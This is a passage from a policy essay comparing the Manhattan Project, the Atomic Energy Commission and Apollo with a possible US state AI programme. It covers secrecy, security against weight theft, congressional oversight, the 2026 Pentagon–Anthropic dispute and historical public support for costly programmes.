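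*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studied the effects of the secrecy orders. Officials had picked out the more important inventions, so simply comparing secret patents with public ones would hide any harm. Gross instead used differences in how long the secrecy lasted. The Patent Office lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945, so an application from the summer of 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from June 1945 for only five months. He compared secret patents with public ones of the same type and year, and checked whether the secret ones did worse when the secrecy had lasted longer. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because they stayed secret after the war.

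Longer secrecy reduced later invention, but only when the original inventor had no contract with the OSRD, Bush's wartime research agency. Among these inventors' secret patents, those from 1945, which were secret for less time, were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited by a later patent, after adjusting for the trend in public patents. The difference appeared mainly in inventions from three to four years later and then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions but did not permanently suppress the original ideas.

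He found no such effect for OSRD contractors, who could ask permission to share their inventions with trusted colleagues. That suggests a large project can avoid much of the damage by letting its own researchers talk to one another, as Oppenheimer did, though people outside the project would still be worse off.

Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Those with a large share of their wartime applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies and those without government contracts. Some may have kept inventing without filing patents. Gross thinks that is less likely, because large companies, which could have relied on trade secrets more easily, changed their behaviour less.

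For evidence on sales, Gross searched the catalogues of DuPont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence covers only one company in one industry, and customers may have been able to buy substitutes elsewhere. Still, it is consistent with a delay of several years in commercial use.

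Gross also found that the secrecy orders worked, in the sense that new words from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only after the war. This suggests that the public did not learn about the inventions during the war, but it can't show whether foreign governments did, since spies' reports would not have been published.

### Apollo in public

NASA took the opposite approach. The 1958 law that created it required the agency to spread information about its work as widely as practicable. Television networks showed its launches live, and around 600 million people watched the first Moon landing. The United States wanted Apollo to impress other countries, so the program had to be public. Publicity also made failures hard to hide. After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress held public hearings, where a senator forced NASA to acknowledge Samuel Phillips's earlier criticism of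 the spacecraft's builder. NASA had not made that criticism public, so even Apollo was only partly open.

The Soviet Union could read NASA's plans and choose which records to take first. In October 1964 it squeezed three men without spacesuits into a capsule, months before NASA's two-man Gemini flights began. The United States lost some prestige as a result, but knowing NASA's plans did not give Soviet engineers a working Moon rocket. Their rocket failed in all four test launches, and the government hid its lunar programme until 1989.

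An AI programme could copy much of this by publishing its goals, accidents and safety tests. It could not safely publish its most capable models, because a rival with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a rival with the plans for a Moon rocket still has to build the rocket.

### Are the AI laboratories already compromised?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated America's leading AI laboratories. The Harris brothers, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former spies and special forces soldiers. One former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the weights of the company's most valuable model unnoticed. He said managers left the flaws unfixed for months.

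In two public cases, a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms, and a Chinese group tried to break into OpenAI employees' accounts by email. These cases show that people try to steal from AI companies and sometimes succeed, but not that every leading laboratory is compromised. That broader claim rests largely on the judgement of anonymous officials, and many of the details are blacked out in the published version. It could well be true, because a good spy would leave little trace, but that also makes it almost impossible to disprove.

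Harris and Harris are more convincing on why companies might protect themselves too little. A company that spends heavily on security pays the whole cost and may fall behind its competitors, but if a foreign state steals its model, much of the harm falls on the rest of the country. This is a good reason for the government to require or subsidize security.

### What protection would take

Harris and Harris use a five-level security scale from a 2024 RAND report. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 should stop even their top-priority operations. To reach level 5, a developer would have to keep the weights on a completely isolated network, disable most communication in the hardware itself and inspect devices constantly. It would also have to block leaks through sound, power use and radio signals, which can reveal what a computer is doing.

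An expert who works with the laboratories said that level 4 would take 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". On that estimate, a company that started in April 2025, when the report came out, would finish between October 2026 and April 2027. Level 5 would almost certainly need new data centres, because builders can't add some of the protections to existing ones. Level 5 would also need trusted parts. One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers, and many power transformers contain Chinese components. Replacing such suppliers would take years.

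Some protection is much cheaper. Former special forces soldiers who inspected one data centre thought an attack costing $20,000–30,000 could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months. Simple additions to the building would stop the cheapest versions of that attack.

Harris and Harris don't give a total price for level 5, and the three bills estimated earlier exclude protection against spies. If security raised the five-gigawatt state developer's construction cost, each 10 percent increase would add $19 billion. If its servers then sat idle for a year while inspectors checked the site, they would lose about $31 billion in value, assuming a four-year life. Slower research could easily cost more than either. Harris and Harris acknowledge that strict rules frustrate researchers, and that falling behind because of security is as bad as falling behind because of theft.

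### Why AI is harder to keep secret than the bomb

Groves had one customer, the US government, but more than a billion people use AI. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. If an isolated site can send out only one megabyte a second, stealing the weights takes nearly 12 days, which gives guards a fair chance to notice. If the model instead sends a billion people 1,000 words each per day, at six bytes a word, six terabytes of text go out daily. That is six times the size of the weights, so a stolen copy could be hidden in the traffic. Developers can limit what each server sends, but the servers have to stay connected to customers. Customers can also train a cheaper model on a better model's answers without stealing any weights.

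A senior researcher at one leading AI laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. The Chinese government can threaten their relatives at home, so the risk of theft is real. But of the four known spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs was born outside the United States. A ban on foreign-born scientists would have kept him out, but also Fermi and Bethe. Excluding half its researchers would certainly harm an AI project, while the theft it was meant to prevent might never happen, and some of those researchers might go to work for the rival. Harris and Harris want better vetting of foreign talent and close monitoring of everyone.

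Methods are the hardest thing to protect. Researchers told Harris and Harris that one good idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that an expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Limits on outgoing data would not stop that conversation. Other researchers may also discover the idea independently. In 1940 the physicist Rudolf Peierls published a way to calculate how much material a nuclear chain reaction needs, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it to conclude that ten kilograms could be enough for a bomb. Useful AI ideas also come from China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, made its training more than ten times as efficient, and American companies can use them for free.

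Secrecy is therefore worthwhile when it protects a particular model's weights, the weak points of a data centre, or instructions for making weapons. It could also hide for a while which research approach a project favours. It probably would not hide the project itself, since a five-gigawatt site is visible from space and needs an enormous power supply, and it could not preserve a permanent lead in methods. If the government does keep methods secret, it could borrow from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which each order expired after a year unless an agency renewed it, and inventors had a right to appeal.

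## How much control did civilians and legislatures have?

Secrecy that hides a programme from a rival can also hide it from legislators. Civilian oversight means that elected bodies, courts and non-military agencies have the power to know what a programme is doing, to fund it or refuse, to direct its work, and to stop it. A body may hold only some of these powers. A committee that can demand any document but has no control over the budget, for example, has only the power to know. A legislature may also have the power to fund a programme without knowing what the money will buy, which leaves it no sound basis for deciding.

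Civilians controlled the Manhattan Project at the highest level. Roosevelt approved it, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was responsible for it, and Vannevar Bush chaired the small committee that supervised General Groves. But few other people in government knew what it was for, and even Harry Truman did not know while he was vice president.

### How Congress paid for a bomb it had not heard of

Robert Patterson (1945), Stimson's deputy, reminded him in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the money came from the Army engineers' budget and a general fund for "expediting production". Patterson and others had told a House subcommittee in closed sessions that a secret project was the reason for their large requests, without saying what it was.

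By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than the War Department could quietly divert. Stimson, Bush and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, went to the leaders of the House, and Stimson and Bush later met a few senators. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson says that only seven or eight members of Congress knew about the $800 million that resulted, about two-fifths of the project's wartime cost. The leaders listed the money under "expediting production" and agreed to discourage questions. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and told not to tell his staff. Edmondson read the floor debates and found that nobody asked about the item.

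As a senator, Truman came close to exposing the project. In June 1943, staff of the committee he chaired on waste in war contracts asked about the Hanford plant at Pasco, Washington. Stimson telephoned Truman and described himself as one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about it, according to the transcript in *Truman* (2005). Truman told him he needn't explain further. But the secret was already leaking, and a month later Truman wrote to a former colleague that the site was for a secret weapon that would produce a terrific explosion. The War Department later refused his committee a visit.

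Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who paid for his own inspections of military sites, was harder to put off. In February 1945 he threatened to demand an investigation. By then the project employed 120,000 people, and rumours of waste had reached Congress. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which might satisfy him "for the time being". Engel saw Oak Ridge that spring, when the project had spent well over half its money.

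Congress's power to fund the bomb was therefore only formal. The few leaders who knew the secret had no staff to check Groves's costs and could hardly ask anyone for help. A defender could still say that elected leaders of both parties had agreed to the secret during a war, and that Truman and Engel chose not to break it.

Edmondson cites the journalist Tim Weiner's view that the 1944 item was the first American "black budget", and the practice has continued since. An AI programme at NASA's peak share of the economy would be difficult to hide this way. It would take about 3.5 percent of federal spending, compared with 1 percent for the Manhattan Project in its peak year, and would cost more than twice as much as all American intelligence agencies combined. A project of a few billion dollars that concentrated on better algorithms would be much easier to hide.

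### What the Truman Committee could do

Congress knew far more about ordinary war contracts. The Senate set up Truman's committee in March 1941 with a budget of $15,000. Its investigators found that an Ohio factory was shipping defective aircraft engines and that a steel company had faked its test results. The committee could summon witnesses and publish its findings, but it couldn't cancel a contract. When it condemned Canol, an oil pipeline in northern Canada, the Army finished the project anyway for about $134 million and shut it down roughly a year later.

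Popular accounts say the committee spent about $360,000 in Truman's three years as chairman and saved $10–15 billion. That would be 3–5 percent of U.S. spending on the war, or at least $28,000 for each dollar the committee spent. Nobody seems to have published the calculation behind the savings estimate. Any such estimate requires a guess about what the armed forces would have wasted otherwise, and the services' own auditors deserve some of the credit. A smaller but better-documented saving comes from General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army construction and reportedly credited the committee's early work on training camps with saving $250 million. Even that is nearly 700 times what the committee spent, so the case for such a committee doesn't depend on the larger estimate.

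### The fight over the atom

After Hiroshima, Congress had to decide who would own the bomb factories. The War Department drafted a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945. It would have given control of atomic energy to a part-time commission, largely independent of the president, on which serving officers could sit. It would also have set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Bush and, at first, Oppenheimer supported the bill because the laboratories were losing staff while nobody knew who would run them. The House committee planned one day of hearings.

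Many of the project's younger scientists feared that the bill would make Groves's wartime rules permanent. They lobbied against it in Washington, and Truman, now president, withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon then led a new committee that took its time. Unlike the wartime leaders of Congress, its senators had their own expert. The record of the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) lists the physicist Edward Condon as their scientific adviser when Groves testified on 28 November.

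Truman signed McMahon's Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Five full-time civilian commissioners, whom the president nominated and the Senate confirmed, took over the plants, the laboratories and all the bomb material. The military still kept some influence. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had alarmed the Senate, which added a military liaison committee and strict secrecy rules. The final law allowed the death penalty for some atomic spying.

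Civilian control changed who could object. Truman refused the military's request for custody of the bombs in 1948, but presidents gave the military most of the bombs during the 1950s. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Truman ordered the work anyway. The commission mostly built what the military asked for and the president approved. Although it was a civilian agency, it also kept the plutonium injections secret.

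Congress oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. It was one of the most powerful committees Congress has ever had. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and it could write legislation for both chambers, which ordinary joint committees can't do. It later gained control over authorizing the commission's whole budget.

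The committee used these powers mainly to push for larger programmes and rarely wanted to stop one. McMahon, its chairman from 1949, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and later members wanted more reactors and submarines. Several members came from states with atomic plants or laboratories. Other legislators lacked the secret information needed to challenge them. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and abolished the committee in 1977.

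### NASA's open budget

The 1958 law that created NASA gave it all space work that was not mainly military and required its head to come from civilian life. From 1959, NASA needed two kinds of law every year, one authorizing its work and another funding it. Congress used this power to cut NASA's fiscal 1964 request from $5.7 billion to $5.1 billion.

Legislators had less say over how NASA reached the Moon. The agency decided in 1962 to send a small lander down from lunar orbit, over the objections of the president's science adviser. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970 as budgets shrank. The table shows ratings of how much control Congress had.

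| | Know | Fund | Direct | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A few leaders | In form only | No | Not in practice |
| Ordinary war contracts | Well, through Truman's committee | Yes | Mostly by publicity | Only by refusing money |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Well, but only one committee | Yes | Yes, usually towards expansion | Yes, but seldom willing |
| Apollo | Well, with gaps such as the Phillips criticism | Yes, every year | A little | Yes, by cutting the budget |

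NASA could be this open partly because another agency did the secret work. The National Reconnaissance Office ran American spy satellites from 1961, and the government did not admit the office existed until 1992. AI is harder to divide into open and secret work, because the same model can write software for a hospital and find weaknesses in a foreign power grid.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the Genesis Mission

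Trump's Super Intelligence Force has civilian leaders and little connection to Congress. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and the former White House adviser David Sacks. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, also lists the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as members.

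The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not mention Congress. It has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The Force can gather a lot of information, but it has no known budget and no announced power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

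Putting an intelligence chief in charge makes sense if the main worry is spying or foreign attacks, but it also makes the important findings more likely to be classified. American law lets a president limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, and lets the defence secretary limit reports on the most sensitive secret programmes to the leaders of the defence committees. If a state AI project were subject to such limits, Congress would know about as much as it did about the Manhattan Project in 1944.

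The Genesis Mission is more open, since the Energy Department publishes its projects and Congress votes on its funding. But the order that created it requires the Energy Secretary to report annually to the president on computing capacity, results and partnerships with companies, while Congress has to ask for its own report.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over the power to direct how the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if he refused.

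It is unclear whether the Act allows this. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguishes the government's well-tested power to put its orders first from its powers to force a company to accept a contract and to allocate goods and services. The government has hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. If the Pentagon only wanted Claude without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms, and Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours that view. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would look much more like ordering a new product, and might also violate the company's freedom of speech. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress did not pass the Act to let officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic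 Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

No court has ruled on the threat, because Hegseth never carried it out. Anthropic refused his terms on 26 February, and the next day he declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, wrote that the only publicly known earlier order of this kind was against a Swiss firm with reported Russian ties. They pointed out that in the same week the administration had called Claude both too important to do without and too dangerous to use. They described the action as close to "the beginning of a partial nationalization".

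Their prediction that the label would fail in court has been half right so far, because Hegseth relied on two laws and two courts disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

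The judges in Washington disagreed mainly over whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a risk. The majority looked at what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, which represents technology companies and dislikes the ruling. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, said the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

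The Pentagon has a serious argument that a commander can't rely on software whose supplier may refuse a mission, and that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. But the Pentagon could have declined to renew the contract and bought from someone else. Congress had set few rules for military AI, so a cabinet secretary and a chief executive were left to settle the matter. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should have settled it.

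The dispute also matters for the cost of mobilization, because a credible threat to a developer's business could give the executive branch some of the control it would get by buying the company, for almost nothing and without a vote in Congress. Buying a leading developer would cost $1 trillion or more and require congressional approval.

### What the next Congress can demand

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so their committee chairs will decide whom to summon. Clayton, Ferguson and most of the cabinet officials on the Force hold Senate-confirmed posts, and such officials normally testify. The president's staff often refuse. Committees can issue subpoenas, but enforcing them can take two years, and AI developers replace their models several times in that period. The House first summoned Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified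 in June 2021.

Congress can act faster through its control of spending. It can forbid an agency to spend anything on a project until the agency delivers a report, and put that condition in a large spending bill that the president would be reluctant to veto. It can also ask GAO to audit the Genesis Mission. The law already requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees by the end of January how it is preparing for advanced AI, including AGI.

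The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, which gives Congress another chance to exercise control. Rozenshtein wrote that the latest extension ran through September 2026. The administration was still spending money under the law in late October, including on a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a critique from the free-market Cato Institute, calls the law a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties have used to subsidize favoured industries. In a renewal, Congress could specify whether the law lets officials rewrite the terms on which a company sells its models.

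Like Senator Sanders's bill, the AI safety bills before the outgoing Congress lapse in January. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Their bill would also have the department give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. A separate bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect employees who report AI dangers.

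The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the government real power to find out what AI developers are doing and to stop them. But it defines an advanced model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, which took less than that according to what Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in December. The bill would also put the Energy Department in charge of judging AI safety while it runs the Genesis Mission. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict between promoting a technology and regulating it.

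### Presidents and chief executives

Many people fear what a president could do with a state AI project. Earlier programmes needed many people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 120,000 at a time, and officials, soldiers and engineers who object to an order can refuse it, delay it or tell a reporter. Aschenbrenner imagined a core team of a few hundred researchers. AI systems could take over much of even that team's work, so a president who controlled them would need far fewer people to cooperate.

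Some AI company employees already resist in this way. During the Anthropic dispute, about 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter urging their bosses to refuse uses such as mass domestic surveillance, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Employees with security clearances in a secret project could not safely publish such a letter.

Supporters of public control reply that a few chief executives already hold similar power, and nobody elected them. An OpenAI official said the company's government contracts would not oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI: "We control which models we deploy." Voters can remove a president, and Congress can investigate or impeach one, but company boards often have less power over chief executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most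 of the staff threatened to leave. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders can't remove him.

This is a strong argument for regulating the companies but a weaker one for owning them. A company head can't tax people, arrest them or command an army, and faces competitors and a government that can change the law. If the government builds the most capable AI itself, the main outside checks are Congress and the courts. The courts took six months to reach the first final ruling on Anthropic's label, and Congress would need good information before it could act.

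The most worrying arrangement would be for company executives to run a classified project for the president. Outsiders would no longer benefit from competition between firms, and they wouldn't get the open budgets and hearings that came with NASA. Congress could reduce that danger by having one agency build the models and giving another the power to refuse their use. The committee overseeing both agencies would need its own technical staff and a frequently changing membership, including some members from places that don't host the data centres.

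## Did public support last?

Congress votes on most programmes every year, and a five-year AI programme would have to survive at least two congressional elections. Its chances would depend on whether voters liked the goal and were willing to pay for it, and polls often show a wide gap between the two. In December 2003, 53 percent of Americans told Gallup they favoured a new programme to send astronauts to the Moon. When the question mentioned "spending billions of dollars", only 31 percent did.

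### The Second World War

Americans were unusually willing to pay for the Second World War. In December 1940, a year before the country entered it, Gallup asked which tax people would prefer to raise money for defence. Fifty-four percent chose an income tax on every family except those on relief, and 30 percent chose a national sales tax. Most families had never paid income tax, so they gave their answers before they had to pay for the war this way.

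Most Americans still approved of the income tax once they were paying it. An average of 87 percent regarded their income tax as fair between 1943 and 1945, according to Gallup's *Fewer Americans Now View Their Income Taxes as Fair* (2013). That share fell to 61 percent in 1946, even though Congress had voted to cut taxes the previous November. Many people had apparently accepted the tax because of the war and stopped seeing it as fair soon after the war ended. Wartime pollsters interviewed too few poor people and Black southerners, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall of 26 points is too large to dismiss.

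A tax for AI would start with much less goodwill. In March 2026, 47 percent of Americans called their income tax fair and 59 percent thought it was too high, according to Gallup's *Americans' Tax Views Remain Negative* (2026). The answers hardly varied with income.

Americans also supported the war by buying bonds. Gallup polls used in *Inflation, War Bonds, and the Rise of Republicans in the 1950s* (Brunet, Hilt and Jaremski, 2023) show that the share of adults who owned war bonds rose from 21 percent in November 1941 to 65 percent in May 1942 and around 85 percent in 1944. That year, net purchases of savings bonds equaled 9.7 percent of Americans' after-tax income.

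People did not buy bonds only out of enthusiasm. Many workers bought them through payroll deductions, and more than five million volunteers helped sell them, so refusing could be awkward. Even so, by the final week of the third national bond drive, in 1943, small investors had pledged only 56 percent of the $5 billion the Treasury wanted from them, according to Time's *The Carrot & the Stick*. Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau told them that the alternative was compulsory saving.

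The political damage from the bonds came after the war. In 1944, 91 percent of adults agreed that the bonds would be a good investment. Someone who bought $100 of bonds in mid-1944 and cashed them at the time of the 1952 election got back about $83 in purchasing power. They would have got back about $110 if prices had risen only as fast as forecasters expected. Brunet and her colleagues found that counties that bought more bonds moved further towards the Republicans in 1952 and 1956 than other counties in the same state. The Republicans had campaigned heavily against inflation.

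Counties that bought many bonds were often richer, which could have made them more Republican anyway, so Brunet and colleagues controlled for wages, war contracts and bank deposits. They also used participation in First World War bond drives to predict purchases in the Second, and got similar results. County figures can't show how individual bondholders voted, and Dwight Eisenhower had other advantages in 1952, including his war record. But the study is good evidence that a government can finance a popular programme in a way that voters later resent.

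The Manhattan Project was secret until August 1945, so it did not need public support, and nobody asked voters in 1943 whether they would spend $2 billion on a bomb that might fail. Gallup found in August 1945 that 85 percent of Americans approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities, but by then the weapon had worked and the war was ending.

### Korea and Vietnam

Support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam was high at first and then fell. The political scientist John Mueller found a similar pattern in both. Each time American casualties increased tenfold, support dropped by about 15 percentage points, according to a passage from his book quoted by Miller (2007). As a formula:

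support = starting level − 15 × log₁₀(casualties)

Public support drops 15 points as casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and another 15 as they rise from 10,000 to 100,000, so each early casualty reduces support more than each later one. Support for the Vietnam War eventually fell below the lowest level recorded for the Korean War, but only after longer fighting and far more casualties. When Gallup asked whether sending troops to Vietnam had been a mistake, 24 percent said yes in August 1965 and 61 percent in May 1971.

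Later researchers doubted that casualties were the real cause of falling support. A war's total casualties can only go up, so almost any steady fall in support will seem to follow them. Support can also fall much faster than Mueller's formula allows. In Korea it went from 66 percent in August 1950 to 39 percent in December, according to History News Network. Under the formula, a 27-point drop would require casualties to grow about 63-fold. Some 5,000 Americans had died by August, so the toll would have had to reach about 315,000 by December, more than eight times the number of Americans who died in the entire war. The more obvious explanation is that China had entered the war and driven the Americans back.

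Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver concluded from cases like this that the public is "defeat-phobic, not casualty-phobic". Sidman and Norpoth (2012) tested casualties against other explanations for public support in both wars and found that the prospect of victory affected it. The stakes matter too. Mueller (2000) reports that in early 1944, after far heavier losses than in the first months of Korea, only 20 percent of Americans would have accepted a peace that left Hitler with the territory he held.

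An AI programme would require money and electricity rather than lives, so the 15-point figure doesn't apply, though the point about victory may. Voters could see the front line move in Korea, but they would find it hard to judge whether their country was winning a race to superintelligence, especially if the programme was secret. Officials could claim progress for years without convincing anyone, or a foreign company could release a better model and suddenly make the effort look like a failure.

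### Apollo was less popular than people remember

The Moon programme was less popular with Americans in the 1960s than is commonly believed. Launius (2003), in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight*, found that a majority thought Apollo was worth its cost only once, around the first landing in July 1969, when 53 percent did. Throughout the decade, 45–60 percent thought the government was spending too much on space.

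The table combines his results with polls reported by SpaceRef (in *Space Travel in the 21st Century*), The New Atlantis and the television station KEYT. The wording of the questions varied, so small differences don't mean much.

| Date | Question, in brief | Share in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1965 | Should the government pay to send astronauts to the Moon? | just over half | Launius |
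| July 1967 | Do you favour the goal of landing on the Moon? | 43% | SpaceRef |
| July 1967 | Is the space programme worth $4 billion a year? | 34% | SpaceRef |
| July 1969 | Was Apollo worth the cost? | 53% | Launius |
| April 1970 | Was the landing worth $4 billion a year for nine years? | 39% | The New Atlantis |
| 1979 | Were the costs justified? | 41% | KEYT |
| 2019 | Were the costs justified? | 64% | KEYT |

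The two July 1967 results show the difference between supporting a goal and being willing to pay for it, though the 9-point gap is much smaller than the one in 2003. The April 1970 question probably made Apollo look worse than it was, because $4 billion a year for nine years is $36 billion, about 40 percent more than Apollo cost even by the Planetary Society's broad count. Many of the people who approved of the spending in 2019 were too young to have paid for it.

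Americans also overestimated how much the government spent on space. In 1997, their average guess was that NASA took 20 percent of the federal budget, when the true share was about 1 percent. Someone who opposes spending 20 percent might accept 1 percent. Voters could also overestimate the cost of an AI programme if they confused it with the far larger sums that technology companies spend.

### How Apollo got its money anyway

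Apollo did not need to be popular because the people who controlled the budget wanted it. Kennedy saw it as a way to beat the Soviet Union. In a private meeting in November 1962, he told NASA's administrator, James Webb, "I am not that interested in space", and said that only the race justified such "fantastic expenditures". Leaders of both parties broadly supported the race, and Congress approved the first large increase in funding in 1961 with little debate. Most voters went along with it. They might have preferred to spend the money on schools or cleaner water, but few chose their representative for that reason.

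The contracts also helped sustain support in Congress, because members who voted against Apollo could be voting against jobs in their own states or districts. By 1965 about 377,000 people worked for NASA's contractors, ten times as many as in 1960. The spacecraft came from California and New York, the rocket stages from several states, and NASA built or expanded centres in Texas, Florida, Alabama and Mississippi. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's funding, represented Houston, where the agency put its new centre for human spaceflight.

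Kennedy's deadline gave the spending an end date and made Apollo harder to cancel, particularly after his assassination in 1963, when the landing became a promise to a dead president. Critics could delay other space projects, but stopping Apollo halfway would have meant admitting that billions of dollars had been spent without a landing.

This protection didn't last. Apollo's annual budget fell by almost a third, from a peak of $2.97 billion in fiscal 1966 to $2.03 billion in fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first landing. Part of the reason was that contractors had already built most of the rockets and spacecraft, so NASA's total budget is better evidence of declining support. It fell from $5.9 billion to about $4 billion over the same period. If Congress had still wanted an expanding space programme, it could have moved the money to whatever came after Apollo. Instead, it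 cut NASA's request for fiscal 1968 by about $500 million, as the Vietnam War and poverty in American cities took priority. Much of that cut fell on plans for the years after the landings.

This would be harder to repeat with an AI programme. A lot of its hardware money would go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which have no representatives in Congress. Finished data centres employ few people, so the local jobs would mostly end with construction. Congress could safely cut Apollo's budget once the rockets existed, but an AI programme would need money to replace its chips every few years. A president could still set a deadline, but superintelligence has no equivalent of the televised Moon landing, which let everyone see that the goal had been met.

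### What happens when voters see the bill

Polls from real wars can't easily separate the effect of a tax on public support from the effects of everything else happening at the time. In *Borrowing Support for War*, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) used experiments instead. They described hypothetical wars to people in the United States and Britain, and varied whether the government would pay with a special tax or, as in recent wars, through the existing budget and debt.

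Daily Kos' *When people have to pay a discrete tax to fund it* reports on a study of 2,500 Americans and 2,122 Britons. A tax to fund a war lowered support for the war by an average of 10 percentage points in the United States and 12 in Britain. The effect was smaller when the war served the national interest (8 points) than when it promoted values (12 points). For the defence of a key ally, a tax cut support from a narrow majority of 51.7 percent to 43.6 percent. In a follow-up study of Americans, taxes lowered support by 12 points and casualties lowered it by 20.

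Other accounts give somewhat different figures. Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War* reports more than 5,000 respondents and an average drop of 11 percent, and Sarah Kreps put the drop at about 16 percent in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018). Some of the difference may come from confusing percentage points with percentages. The fall from 51.7 to 43.6 percent is about 8 percentage points, or about 16 percent of the original support.

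The experiments show that mentioning a tax reduces support, but they don't quite show that people prefer debt. Support might also have fallen in the other group if they had been told how much interest their children would pay. Governments rarely describe borrowing that way, so the result is still a fair guide to politics.

Public support also depends on who pays. In two experiments reported in *Self-interest, partisanship, and the conditional influence of taxation on support for war*, Kriner, Lechase and Cappella Zielinski (2018) found that broad taxes that fall more heavily on people with low incomes reduced support for war, while taxes aimed at the wealthy did not. Self-interest explained only part of this, because party loyalty also affected how people judged the tax.

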